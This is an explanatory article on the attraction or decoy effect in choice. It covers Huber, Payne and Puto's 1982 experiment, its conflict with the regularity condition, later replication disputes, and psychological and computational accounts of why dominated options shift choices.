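# The decoy experiment of Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) and the violation of regularity

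## What did Huber, Payne and Puto test, and what did they find?

The attraction effect is an increase in the proportion of people who choose one option on a menu, the set of options on offer, after another option is added. It can occur when the new option is plainly worse than that option but not plainly worse than another on the menu. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported this pattern in 1982, and many later researchers call it the asymmetric dominance effect. It interests psychologists, economists and marketing researchers because, in most mathematical models of choice, adding an option can never increase the proportion of people who choose an existing one.

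Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, illustrated the idea with six-packs of beer. The buyer knows only each brand's price and its average quality rating out of 100 in a blind taste test. One brand costs $1.80 and has a rating of 50, and another costs $2.60 and has a rating of 70. Neither is better on both price and quality, so the buyer must decide whether 20 more points of quality are worth another 80 cents. The researchers then added a third brand, which costs $1.80 and has a rating of 40. It costs the same as the first brand but has a lower rating, so a buyer has no reason to pick it over the first. It is still cheaper than the $2.60 brand.

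One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. The $1.80 beer with a rating of 50 dominates the added beer, but the $2.60 beer does not, which is why the effect is also called the asymmetric dominance effect. The $1.80 beer is therefore the target, the $2.60 beer is the competitor, and the added beer is the decoy. Among the students in the experiment, 43% chose the target when the competitor was the only alternative, and 63% chose it when the decoy was also offered.

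### Regularity, and why theorists trusted it

The result conflicts with a condition called regularity, which holds if adding options to a menu never raises the probability of choosing any option already on it. McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober (2024), in *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice*, say the asymmetric dominance effect occurs when the probability of choosing a target x is higher from {x, y, z} than from {x, y}, where y is a competitor and z is a decoy. On this definition, every instance of the effect violates regularity.

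The independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is a stricter condition than regularity. It requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever other options are available. Any addition that breaks regularity also breaks IIA. Suppose the target and the competitor each have a choice share of 50%, so the odds between them are 1 to 1. If a decoy raises the target's share to 60%, the competitor can have at most 40%, and the odds become at least 3 to 2. But an addition can break IIA without breaking regularity. Suppose the new brand is instead a near-copy of the $2.60 beer under a different label, and the people who like that beer divide evenly between the two labels. The shares become 50%, 25% and 25%. The odds between the original brands are now 2 to 1, which breaks IIA, but neither brand has gained share, so regularity holds.

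R. Duncan Luce's 1959 choice model gives each option a fixed positive value, and an option's share is its value divided by the total value of all the options on the menu. Options with values 3 and 2 get 60% and 40%. If an option with value 1 joins them, they get 50% and about 33%, which keeps the ratio at 3 to 2. A new brand therefore takes choices from the old ones in proportion to their shares, and marketing researchers used this prediction to forecast the sales of new products. Critics soon produced cases in which proportionality fails, and by 1982 theorists had largely accepted that it can fail when the new option is nearly a copy of an old one. Many researchers came to prefer what Amos Tversky called the similarity hypothesis, that a new option takes disproportionately many choices from the options most like it.

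Tversky's 1972 model, elimination by aspects, can account for the effect of similarity between options. The chooser picks a feature at random, with more important features more likely to be picked, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. This model can violate IIA but not regularity. Luce's model also obeys regularity, because a larger menu only adds to the sum in the denominator. So do random utility models, which add a random part to each option's value.

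Experiments also seemed to support regularity. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak had found in 1963 that choices among gambles violated proportionality but satisfied regularity. In a 1977 review, Luce wrote that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not disconfirmed. Later evidence suggests that this was a fair judgement about menus in general. McCausland and colleagues tested 32 kinds of choice, from pizzas to flight itineraries, on 1,042 Canadian adults. Each kind had five options, and the experiment covered every menu of two or more of them. For most kinds of choice, the data mildly favoured regularity or gave little evidence either way, but the support was much stronger when all 32 were combined. Some of the 32 were included specifically to provoke the attraction effect or other context effects.

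Huber and his co-authors took two imagined exceptions to regularity from a 1974 paper by Ruth Corbin and A. A. J. Marley. In the first, a woman in a small town is choosing between two hats and does not want one that somebody else could also buy. If the shop stocks a duplicate of one hat, she becomes more likely to buy the other. In the second, a diner refuses to order the most expensive dish in a restaurant. If the kitchen adds a more expensive one, the dish he had ruled out becomes acceptable. In both examples the person follows a rule about the set of options, such as wanting something unique. Huber and his co-authors wanted a violation that did not depend on such a rule and that would occur across ordinary products.

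Earlier tests had little chance of finding a violation of regularity with decoys, because they seldom included dominated options. Luce had restricted his model to menus without them, and there was a technical reason to do so. In models of this family, the probability of choosing one option over another depends on the distance between them on a single scale of value. If nobody ever picks the decoy over the target, the decoy must lie infinitely far below it. But some people would pick the decoy over the competitor, and some pick the competitor over the target, so both of those distances are finite and cannot add up to an infinite one. Researchers could also reasonably suppose that people first eliminate a dominated option and then choose among the rest as if it had never been there, in which case decoys would have no effect.

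### The design

The participants were 153 graduate and undergraduate business students, who made hypothetical choices among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film. Each option had two attributes, such as ride quality and petrol mileage for cars, driving time and food quality for restaurants, and distortion and years to breakdown for television sets. The students read a short description of the situation and ticked one option, on the understanding that they had no other information.

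Huber, Payne and Puto randomly assigned the students to four groups, each of which saw a different version of every menu. Each product class had one fixed pair of options, and each option was the target for two of the groups. One beer menu, for example, made the $2.60 brand the target by adding a decoy that had the same rating of 70 but cost $3.00.

The position of the decoy varied as well. When the $1.80 beer was the target, the four placements were these:

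- Range (R): $1.80 with a rating of 40. The decoy matches the target on price and extends the range of quality downwards.
- Extreme range (R*): $1.80 with a rating of 30, which extends the range further.
- Frequency (F): $2.20 with a rating of 50. The decoy matches the target on quality and adds another price between the two original ones.
- Range-frequency (RF): $2.20 with a rating of 40, worse than the target on both attributes.

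The names refer to explanations Huber, Payne and Puto had in mind, in which the range and number of values on an attribute change how much that attribute counts. Of the 24 combinations of product, target and placement, eight used R, eight used F, four used R* and four used RF.

Two weeks later, some of the students chose again from the same menus with the decoys removed. Everyone who made both sets of choices saw the three-option menus first, which matters when interpreting the results.

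### The results

Huber, Payne and Puto compared 93 students' choices with and without the decoy. The target's share was 53% without the decoy and 56% with it. In 109 cases a student had picked the target on one occasion and the competitor on the other, and 63% of these reversals favoured the target when the decoy was present, an imbalance significant at the 5% level. Regularity, however, concerns the target's share of all choices, so a switch from the target to the decoy should count as a loss for the target. With the eight such cases included, the split was 59% to 41% and significant only at the 10% level. Both tests treat each student's six choices as separate observations, which probably makes the results look slightly more significant than they should. Huber and colleagues attributed the small shift to students who simply repeated their answers from two weeks earlier.

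The difference was larger in the comparison across respondents, where the target's share averaged 9.2 percentage points higher with a decoy than without. The target gained in 18 of the 24 combinations. About 2% of choices went to the decoy.

The shares without a decoy in that comparison come from the retest, not from a separate group of students. Huber, Payne and Puto explained in the July 1981 version of *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* that 102 of the students who had already chosen with decoys present did the task again without them. The reported figure in the 1982 results is the share choosing the target over the competitor, and the group sizes add up to between 147 and 151 for each product class, not 153. The calculation evidently leaves out the few students who chose the decoy, which raises the target's share slightly. In the 1981 version's tally of all 153 students, the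 target gained 7.0 points on average and gained in 10 of 12 comparisons.

| Product class | Average gain in points, decoy choosers left out (1982) | Average gain in points, all students counted (1981) |
|---|---|---|
| Television sets | 16.0 | 13.0 |
| Cars | 13.0 | 10.5 |
| Restaurants | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| Beer | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Film | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Lotteries | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| All six | 9.2 | 7.0 |

For a test of regularity the right-hand column is the appropriate one. The effect survives there, except in lotteries, where it vanishes.

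The unusual baseline cancels out of the average gains. For beer, with all students counted, the $1.80 brand got 49% when it was the target, and the $2.60 brand got 69% when it was. Without decoys the two brands had 43% and 57%, so the gains were 6 and 12 points, or 9 on average. If the retest had come out at 50% each, the gains would have been −1 and 19, and the average would still be 9. Whatever the true shares without a decoy are, they add up to 100%, so under regularity the two target shares could not add up to more than 100%. They add up to 118% for beer, 126% for television sets and 99% for lotteries. These totals do not depend on the retest, because they compare randomly assigned groups that all saw decoys, but the count of 18 gains in 24 does.

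Choice shares across different people can be used to test whether every individual satisfies regularity. McCausland and colleagues point out that if everyone in a population satisfies regularity, the population's choice probabilities must satisfy it too, because averaging preserves the inequality. A true violation in the population therefore implies that at least one person violates regularity, but it doesn't show how many do.

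If nobody picks the decoy, the shares of the target and the competitor still add up to 100%, so any change means that one of them has gained, which is technically a violation of regularity. Huber, Payne and Puto called such violations "rather uninteresting" even when they are statistically significant. In the beer data, one violation was opposite to the predicted direction. With the RF decoy, 35% of the students chose the $1.80 target, compared with 43% in the retest, so the competitor's share was 65% rather than 57%. In a group of 37 students, chance could easily produce a difference of eight points. The experiment is persuasive because the researchers predicted the direction of the change, and 18 of the 24 differences went that way when chance alone would give about 12.

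The gains also depended on where the decoy was placed. R and R* decoys raised the target's share by 13 points on average, RF decoys by 8 and F decoys by 4. All of these gains except F's were statistically significant. R and R* decoys both did significantly better than F decoys, and no other difference between placements was statistically significant. The R* average is the least certain of the four because it comes from only four comparisons. In one of them, a television set's share rose from 25% to 62%, while the gains in the other three averaged only about six points. The data therefore do not show whether a more extreme decoy works better or worse than a moderate one.

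The results were also inconsistent with the similarity hypothesis. A decoy usually resembles the target more than it resembles the competitor, so on that hypothesis the target should have lost the most when the decoy was added, but it gained. The F decoy, which lies nearest to the competitor, helped the target least, and the range decoys helped it most. Huber, Payne and Puto regarded this second pattern as speculative until someone had a better measure of relative similarity.

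Huber, Payne and Puto argue that earlier experiments missed the effect because a viable new option takes many choices from the original options, which can hide any shift between them. A decoy that attracts only 2% of choices takes too few to hide the shift. If they are right, ordinary new products may also shift choices towards one rival or another, but without raising that rival's share above its original level, which would violate regularity.

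Huber and colleagues were cautious about applying their findings to markets, because their menus had only three options and two attributes, and they expected dominance to be harder to notice with more of either. They gave the hypothetical example of a shop with camel hair jackets at $100 and $150, where the $150 jacket starts to sell once a $250 jacket hangs beside it. The $250 jacket is not strictly dominated, however, since it may well be the best made. To test for the effect in real purchases, they suggested adding decoys to some copies of a mail-order catalogue and comparing the orders.

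## Does the effect replicate, and under what conditions?

Researchers have reported the attraction effect in dozens of experiments since 1982, using two tests. Some researchers compare a two-option menu with a menu that also contains the decoy, and check whether the target's share rises. Others give every participant three options and vary which of the two original options the decoy is meant to help.

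Only the comparison with a two-option menu tests regularity directly. Castillo (2017), in *The attraction effect and its explanations*, formally defines the comparison between two decoys. The original options are x and y. Only x dominates the decoy x′, and only y dominates the decoy y′. The effect occurs if people choose x more often from {x, y, x′} than from {x, y, y′}, and y more often from {x, y, y′} than from {x, y, x′}. This pattern shows that the menu affects choice, but it can occur while regularity holds.

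Suppose x and y get 50% each on their own. With x′ on the menu, the shares are 48% for x, 40% for y and 12% for the decoy. With y′, they are 40%, 48% and 12%. Each option's share is eight points higher with its own decoy than with its rival's, but it never exceeds the 50% it gets without a decoy. A comparison of two decoys shows a violation of regularity only if the two target shares add up to more than 100%, as they did for beer in 1982. Many researchers also exclude the people who chose the decoy, which in this example would raise the 48% to 55% and make it look as if regularity had been violated.

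*Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands* (Heath and Chatterjee, 1995) reports a meta-analysis of earlier experiments. Choices violated IIA throughout, but they violated regularity only when the target was the higher-quality brand. Decoys for lower-quality brands typically did not raise those brands' shares. The paper also reports a large experiment on two populations. The more traditional population showed the same asymmetry and the other showed the reverse, so the asymmetry may not hold for every group of buyers.

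Castillo ran both tests on 207 people in Nottingham, who chose among gambles and played one of their choices for real money. Adding a decoy for the safer gamble raised that gamble's share by 5.3 percentage points over the two-option menu, and most of the increase came from one of the four sets of gambles. A decoy for the riskier gamble raised its share by an insignificant 1 point. The gap between the two three-option menus was larger, at 6.8 points, partly because it should roughly equal the sum of the two gains when nobody chooses the decoy. Participants chose a decoy only 10 times in 5,794 choices.

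### The 2014 challenge

In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) argued that most demonstrations of the attraction effect relied on an artificial format that described every attribute of every option with a number. Shoppers choosing a television look at the screens instead of comparing picture-quality ratings of 7.3 and 8.8.

Frederick and colleagues ran 38 studies. They found a significant attraction effect in four of five cases where people saw only numbers, and in two of five where a picture or verbal description accompanied the numbers. In the other 27 studies, people could see, touch or taste at least one attribute, or learned about it in some other way without a number. None of these produced a significant attraction effect, and one produced a significant repulsion effect, a shift away from the target.

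The repulsion effect appeared in a choice between bottled waters. Volvic's share fell from 70% to 52% when the menu also included a brand called Duck Fart Spring Water. Only 2% chose the decoy, so the competitor's share rose from 30% to about 46%. That rise also violates regularity, but an attraction effect would have raised Volvic's share instead.

These tests were strict because Frederick and colleagues counted everyone who chose the decoy as having chosen the competitor when the target's share rose, and as having chosen the target when it fell. A null result under this rule means they could not show a violation of regularity, but the decoy may still have influenced choices. In a choice between hotel rooms, for example, 13% chose the decoy, so the target's share fell from 70% to 67% and the competitor's fell from 30% to about 20%. If they had excluded the people who chose the decoy, the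 target's share would have risen from 70% to 77%. With 129 participants, neither change is strong evidence.

The most informative studies kept the options constant and changed only the format. In one, 507 people chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516, with a 23% chance of $507 as the decoy. Some participants read the probabilities as percentages, and others saw them as the shaded part of a wheel. A second study, with 791 people, used smaller prizes. In a third, 240 people chose between a $503 television and a $350 one, with a worse $339 set as the decoy. They either read ratings of picture quality or saw sample images.

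| Choice | Format | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, large prizes | Percentages | 14% | 28% |
| Gambles, large prizes | Wheels | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles, small prizes | Percentages | 21% | 37% |
| Gambles, small prizes | Wheels | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions | Ratings | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions | Images | 53% | 35% |

All three increases with numbers are statistically significant. None of the changes with wheels or images is, although the fall from 53% to 35% is close to significance (p = 0.07). In the gamble studies, the target's share with a decoy is almost the same in both formats. The results differ because the risky gamble was more popular with wheels in the two-option menus. The wheels therefore changed people's attitude to the risky gamble even without a decoy, which makes it harder to conclude that they only blocked the decoy's influence.

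Frederick and colleagues repeated the television study with 4,033 web users who had to answer a question before they could continue reading a page. The target's share went from 29% to 28% with ratings and from 24% to 17% with images, so the raw data show no attraction effect. But 16% of respondents chose the decoy with ratings and 13% with images, which suggests that many were clicking at random. After subtracting an equal number of presumed random answers from each option, Frederick and colleagues found a rise from 10% to 23% with ratings and no effect with images. The result with ratings thus depends on their assumption about random answers. The near-significant repulsion effect did not return.

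They also failed to reproduce five published attraction effects that had used less stylised options, and the best-known classroom example, from Dan Ariely's 2008 book *Predictably Irrational*. Ariely reports that a decoy raised the target's share from 32% to 84% among his business students.

Yang and Lynn independently reached a similar conclusion in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014). In 91 attempts across 23 product classes, they found a reliable effect 11 times. That is more than the five or so significant results that chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold, but significantly fewer than they should have found given the statistical power of their studies. With pictures or meaningful verbal descriptions, the effect appeared no more often than chance would predict.

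### The replies

Huber, Payne and Puto replied the same year with five conditions that weaken the effect:

- People already have a strong preference between the two original options.
- They do not notice that the target dominates the decoy.
- They differ widely in how much weight they give each attribute.
- They find the decoy repellent.
- They like the decoy enough to choose it.

Several of the 2014 menus clearly meet one of these conditions. One decoy was a mouldy orange, and another was jalapeño popcorn, which is worse than butter popcorn only to people who dislike jalapeños. In *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, Simonson argued more broadly that the effect will disappear whenever other reasons for choosing are stronger or people are unlikely to notice that one option dominates another. He argued that properly designed studies often find the effect, especially when price is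 one of the attributes, and that most of Yang and Lynn's studies did not properly test it.

These objections do not invalidate the gamble studies. The same gambles produced an effect when people read the probabilities as percentages, and only one person in the two wheel versions chose the decoy. In a follow-up, people who estimated the probabilities from the wheels were almost exactly right on average, so they could evidently see which gamble was worse.

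Huber, Payne and Puto also acknowledged that they had searched for choice sets in which the effect would appear, reported a null result in data from 586 survey respondents, and thought that strict cases of asymmetric dominance were rare in markets. The 1982 violation is still real despite the search, since a single genuine exception is enough to refute a universal rule. But the size of the effect in hand-picked choice sets is weak evidence of its size in others.

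A list of five conditions also risks letting researchers explain away every failure afterwards. Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2020) addressed this in *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice* by designing a test that met the conditions. People chose among real films, which they knew by title, and the attraction effect was almost exactly zero.

### Quantities and qualities

The effect cannot require attributes to be presented as numbers, because biologists have reported it in honeybees, frogs and hummingbirds. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, proposed that it depends on whether people can perceive an attribute as a magnitude. Size qualifies, since one bottle can look twice as large as another, but whether a bottle is red or green does not.

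In their main experiment, people in the United Kingdom imagined shopping for olive oil and chose from a photograph of two or three bottles. The big bottle cost more than the small one, and each decoy was the same size as its target but contained less oil. The big bottle's share rose from 42.5% to 69.9% with its decoy, and the small bottle's share rose from 57.5% to 80.1% with its own. These figures leave out the 24 people who chose a decoy, but that can't account for the result, because the big bottle would still have had about 67% even if all 24 had been in the group that saw its decoy. Regularity failed for both targets, so the asymmetry that Heath and Chatterjee found did not appear.

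The effect persisted when Brendl and colleagues added price tags or separated the decoy from its target. They also found it with auditorium seats, photographs that varied in size and resolution, and a game in which the white area of a pool table represented both the chance of winning and the prize. Those experiments compared only three-option menus.

The pool tables most closely resemble Frederick and colleagues' probability wheels, since both show a probability as an area. The big table's share was 42.4% with its own decoy and 31.5% with the small table's decoy, a much smaller difference than for the bottles. A visible quantity evidently doesn't guarantee an effect, and Brendl and colleagues consider it neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

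Attributes without a natural scale produced the opposite result. In a choice between two logos with different typefaces, a decoy with badly spaced letters reduced the share of the logo in the same typeface from 55.0% to 46.0%. A distorted arrow sign reduced the share of the normal sign in similar colours from 40.3% to 31.5%. Only two of the people who saw the distorted sign chose it, so almost all of the loss went to the competitor, whose gain again violated regularity. A third experiment, with scarves, had the same result but is weaker evidence, because 677 of about 1,500 participants preferred the supposed decoy to the target or had no preference between them, and Brendl and colleagues had to exclude them.

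The bottle and logo experiments differed in product as well as in type of attribute. Still, the distinction between types of attribute fits much of the earlier evidence. Films and flavours of jelly bean differ mainly in kind. Scatterplots show quantities, and Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016) reports good evidence for the effect in two experiments with them. A third experiment, which used real datasets, was inconclusive.

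### A large test of presentation

*A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how a menu's layout affects the result. In a registered report, a journal accepts a study's plan before the researchers collect the data, which prevents them from choosing their analysis to suit the result. The 2,293 participants, 1,996 of whom saw three-option menus, each made 12 hypothetical choices across six kinds of product, such as paper towels, laptops and flats. Hasan and colleagues varied the order of the options, whether numbers or bar charts showed the attributes, and whether each option occupied a row or a column, in 24 combinations.

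Their measure was the number of people who chose the target divided by the number who chose either the target or the competitor. Each original option was the target about half the time, so this share should be 50% if decoys have no effect. It was about 60%, and significantly above 50% in 23 of the 24 combinations. In the remaining combination it was 54%, which was not significant after correction.

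- **Order.** The relative share was highest, at 66%, when the decoy came first, the target second and the competitor third. It was lowest, at 56% and 57%, in the two orders that put the competitor between the other two.
- **Format.** It was 62% with numbers and 58% with bar charts. An exploratory analysis found this difference only for products taken from an earlier experiment.
- **Rows or columns.** It was 60% either way, although an earlier study had found that the effect disappeared in one of these layouts.

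This analysis tested whether the menu affects choices, and it excluded people who chose the decoy. But the published figures also allow a rough test of regularity. The main regression covers 22,524 of the 23,952 three-option choices, which implies that about 6% went to the decoy. The target therefore received about 57% of all choices. Regularity allows an average of at most 50%, so these choices very probably violate it too.

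Hasan and colleagues also reused menus that had worked before, taking paper towels and highlighters from a 2014 experiment in which the relative shares had been 82% and 80%. In the new data, the two products together reached 66% when attributes were shown as numbers and 61% when they were shown as bar charts. Three products with newly chosen values reached 59% and 57%, respectively. Hasan and colleagues suggest selection as one explanation, but the new products were also more expensive and had both attributes on the same ten-point scale.

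Some replications may have failed because the decoy was not asymmetrically dominated in practice. Rath and colleagues (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, argue this about tasks in which people pick the largest shape. For example, the target might be 10 units wide and 5 high, and the competitor 5 wide and 10 high. A decoy 8 wide and 5 high has an area of 40, and the other two shapes each have an area of 50, so both dominate it when people judge area. The decoy seems to be dominated only by the target if width and height are compared separately, because it is wider than the competitor.

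Rath and colleagues designed star-like shapes so that people found the decoy much easier to reject when comparing it with the target than with the competitor. They found an attraction effect when they arranged three of these shapes in a triangle. Rectangles in the same arrangement produced no overall effect, whereas earlier researchers had reported a repulsion effect. These experiments tested judgements of size, so they bear on consumer choice only by analogy.

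### Real money and real purchases

Most of this evidence comes from people who neither paid for what they chose nor received it. Castillo notes that only one of the 52 marketing experiments in a 2015 review used real incentives. Castillo's participants, who played for money, shifted by about 7 points on average between the two decoys when the same person faced both. An earlier experiment by Kaisa Herne, also with real incentives, found a shift of about 24 points. The effect also varied between participants. Castillo classed 100 of Castillo's 207 participants as consistent because they always or almost always made the same choice, whichever decoy was present. One possible reason for the smaller effect is that Castillo gave the riskier gamble a 20% higher expected value. Most earlier experiments used gambles of equal expected value, a practice that Castillo says Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016)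 had criticised.

Lang (2026), in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, reviewed 460 assessments of 15 effects of menu composition, published in leading marketing journals over more than 40 years. The assessments have become more realistic since 2015, but their realism is low overall. Their most serious shortcoming is that choices usually have no economic consequences. The attraction effect is still among the best supported of the 15, and researchers have demonstrated it in real purchasing environments.

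The effect does not necessarily weaken when choices have real consequences. Lang cites a 2017 study by Marcel Lichters and colleagues in which the effect was larger when people had to pay for their choice than when it was hypothetical. The evidence on letting people buy nothing is mixed. Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson found in 2003 that this option strengthened the effect, but in a 2016 study with real consequences, Gomez and colleagues found a significant effect only when people had to choose a product.

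Shops also differ from laboratories in ways that a payment does not remove. Devine (2025) points out that several biases can act on a shopper at once, such as anchoring on the first price seen, and that controlled tasks may therefore overstate the influence of decoys. In a 2024 study cited by Lang, Fridman and colleagues found a weaker attraction effect when people could try a sample before choosing.

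## Why would an option nobody wants change what people choose?

A decoy might change how large the differences between the other options look. It might give people a reason to choose the target, or bias the comparisons they make before they decide. It might also carry information that a sensible person would use. Researchers have developed all four ideas, which lead to different predictions about which decoys should work and on whom.

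### Changing how the attributes look

Huber and colleagues started from work by the psychologist Allen Parducci, who had found that people rate a given difference as smaller when the values around it cover a wider range. A decoy with a very low quality rating could therefore make the competitor's lead in quality look smaller.

Suppose a buyer cares equally about price and quality, and judges each difference as a fraction of that attribute's range on the menu. If the menu has only the target ($1.80, rated 50) and the competitor ($2.60, rated 70), the target's price advantage is 80 cents out of a range of 80, and the competitor's quality advantage is 20 points out of a range of 20. Both fractions equal 1, so the beers tie. None of the four decoys changes the price range, but three of them change the quality range.

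| Decoy | Quality range | Target's price advantage | Competitor's quality advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 to 70 | 1 | 20/20 = 1 |
| F ($2.20, rated 50) | 50 to 70 | 1 | 20/20 = 1 |
| R ($1.80, rated 40) | 40 to 70 | 1 | 20/30 = 0.67 |
| RF ($2.20, rated 40) | 40 to 70 | 1 | 20/30 = 0.67 |
| R* ($1.80, rated 30) | 30 to 70 | 1 | 20/40 = 0.50 |

If decoys worked only by widening the range, R* should help the target most, R and RF should help it equally, and F should do nothing. The observed gains were 13 points for both R and R*, 8 for RF and 4 for F. Huber and colleagues concluded that a wider range could not be the whole explanation, because stretching it further had no extra effect, though there were too few R* comparisons for the evidence to be decisive. They also suggested that people may not notice that the target dominates an RF decoy, because they have to check both attributes.

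Parducci's range-frequency theory also concerns the number of values within the range. People tend to rate two values further apart when more values lie between them. A decoy at $2.20 might therefore make the gap between $1.80 and $2.60 feel wider and so favour the cheaper beer. Huber, Payne and Puto tried F decoys for this reason, but the decoys' small, insignificant gain gives the idea little support.

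Douglas Wedell tested these ideas with gambles in 1991. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) describes two of the menus. One offered an 83% chance of $12, a 67% chance of $15 and, as the decoy, a 78% chance of $10, which only the $12 gamble dominates. The other menu replaced the decoy with a 62% chance of $13, which only the $15 gamble dominates. The $12 and $15 gambles are each worth about $10 on average, so participants had little reason to prefer either. In about 20% of cases, participants picked the dominating gamble from both menus. This compares two decoys, so it does not test regularity.

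Wedell wanted to distinguish three mechanisms. A decoy might change how much a whole attribute counts, change how good a particular prize or probability looks, or leave both unchanged and add a bonus to the option that dominates it. The critical test was a decoy called R′, which was worse than both original gambles on the same attribute. It widened the range of that attribute without making either gamble the only one to dominate it. If a wider range were enough, R′ should have shifted choices as R did. R, F and RF all shifted choices towards the target, but R′ did not.

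That result favours a bonus for dominance over any account that relies on range alone. But the bonus does little more than describe the effect, because it doesn't explain why beating a poor option should make the target more attractive than the competitor.

### Dominance as a reason

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people who are unsure what they want choose the option supported by the best reasons. A buyer could defend the cheap beer by saying that price matters more than quality, but a listener might disagree. Nobody can dispute that the cheap beer is better than the decoy. The effect should therefore be larger when people expect others with unknown tastes to judge their choices.

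Simonson tested this on 372 students in marketing courses at three universities. Some were promised complete confidentiality. Others had to put their names on the questionnaire and were told that the class would evaluate their decisions and might ask for justifications. Within each condition, different students saw the two-option menu and the menus with decoys, so the baseline avoids the weakness of the 1982 retest. The table shows each target's share without a decoy and with its own decoy.

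| Target | Confidential choices | Choices open to evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| $1.90 beer, quality 65 | 36% → 42% | 27% → 44% |
| $2.80 beer, quality 75 | 64% → 67% | 73% → 87% |
| Car with the better ride | 33% → 59% | 44% → 65% |
| Car with the better mileage | 67% → 69% | 56% → 83% |

The average gain was about 9 points when choices were confidential and about 20 when students expected an evaluation. Simonson also fitted a statistical model that adjusted for how important each student had said the attributes were. Its coefficients imply that dominating a decoy multiplied an option's odds of being chosen by about 3.2 when choices were confidential and by about 5 when students expected an evaluation. The difference between the conditions is significant at the 5% level.

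Expecting to be evaluated also changed students' choices in ways unrelated to dominance. Without a decoy, it made the cheap beer less popular, and with the decoy, the cheap beer's share was only 2 points higher than in the confidential condition. Simonson thought that many students expected their classmates to approve of the better beer. This is plausible, but it also shows a weakness of the theory, because researchers can't easily tell in advance which reason people will act on. The manipulation was also fairly weak. On a scale from 0 to 10, students in the evaluation condition rated their chance of having to justify a choice at only 4.2 on average, compared with 2.2 for the others.

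Two further studies looked at the reasons for people's choices. In one, 100 psychology students rated how the class would react to each choice. They thought an option would be easier to justify and less open to criticism when it dominated another. In the other, Simonson recorded 21 graduate students as they thought aloud. One student had rated the importance of distance to a supermarket 10 out of 10 and the importance of variety 4. The student first chose the nearest shop, then noticed that a more distant one beat a third shop on both distance and variety, and switched to it.

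Students who chose a dominating option explained the choice by its dominance or overall attractiveness in 65% of cases, compared with 23% for other decisions. Most did not begin by saying that one attribute mattered more. Their deliberations also tended to be longer, which suggests that dominance settled difficult decisions but did not spare people the effort.

Simonson used the theory to predict a new effect, the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it is the middle one available. A calculator with 16 functions and a 3% risk of needing repair had a 26% share when it was at one extreme and a 48% share when it was in the middle. Across five product classes, the average increase was 17.5 percentage points. However, expecting to be evaluated significantly strengthened the effect only in a pilot, not in the main study. The students who rated justifications thought a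 middle option was less likely to attract criticism, but no easier to justify.

Ariely and Wallsten (1995), in *Seeking subjective dominance in multidimensional space*, argued that people actively look for dominance because it simplifies the task, an explanation that does not require an audience. In three experiments, they found that the irrelevant option's relation to the others changed both the weights of the attributes and the values of the options. A search for dominance could therefore produce the shifts in weight and value that range theory treats as causes.

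Huber and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation in 1982, based on mental effort. Comparing the target with the decoy is easy, while comparing either with the competitor requires weighing price against quality. A person who wants to save effort may make only the easy comparison and choose the better of the two.

Trueblood, Liu and colleagues, in *Attentional Dynamics Explain the Elusive Nature of Context Effects*, cite reports of the decoy effect in monkeys and even slime moulds. If the effect does occur in organisms that don't give reasons for their choices, reasons cannot be its general explanation. People may still treat dominance as a reason, in addition to some simpler process.

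### Comparisons that add up over time

A third family of theories describes that simpler process as a build-up of preference from many small comparisons. In the multiattribute linear ballistic accumulator, which Jennifer Trueblood and colleagues published in 2014, each option has a running total, and the person chooses the option whose total reaches a threshold first. Each total rises at a constant rate during a decision, but that rate varies randomly from one decision to the next. An option's average rate depends on how well it compares with each of the others.

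The beer menu with the R decoy shows why this helps the target. Let 40 cents or 10 quality points count as one unit.

- **Target against competitor:** the target is two units ahead on price and two behind on quality, so the net difference is zero.
- **Target against decoy:** the prices are equal and the target is one unit ahead on quality.
- **Competitor against decoy:** the competitor is three units ahead on quality and two behind on price, a net lead of one.

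If all these differences counted equally, the target and the competitor would have the same total. The model breaks the tie by giving small differences more weight than large ones, on the assumption that people pay more attention to values that are hard to tell apart. Suppose, for illustration, that the weight is 1/2 for a difference of one unit, 1/4 for two and 1/8 for three. The target then gains 1 × 1/2 = 0.5 from its comparison with the decoy. The competitor gains 3 × 1/8 = 0.375 on quality but loses 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 on price, for a total of −0.125. The target is now ahead because the decoy, which it beats, is the option most similar to it.

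Multialternative decision field theory, an earlier model, produces the same result differently. At each moment the chooser attends to one attribute and compares every option with the average of the others. Options also suppress one another, more strongly the more similar they are. The decoy compares badly, so the preference for it becomes negative. Its suppression then has the reverse effect and raises preference for the other options, especially the target, which is most similar to it. The accumulator model produces the effect without this suppression, and researchers can fit it to data more easily because they can calculate its choice probabilities without lengthy simulations.

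If the cause is a general process of comparison, the effect should also appear outside shopping. Trueblood et al. (2013) tested this in *Not Just for Consumers* by asking students which of three rectangles had the largest area, with height and width in place of price and quality. Among the 49 students analyzed, the effect was strongest with R decoys, weaker with RF decoys and not significant with F decoys, the same order as in 1982. This result counts against explanations that depend on markets or products, but later experiments with rectangles have been less consistent.

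Jonathan Pettibone tested the effect of time pressure by showing people three options for 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds before they chose. The attraction and compromise effects were smaller when they had less time, as one would expect if the effects build up while people deliberate.

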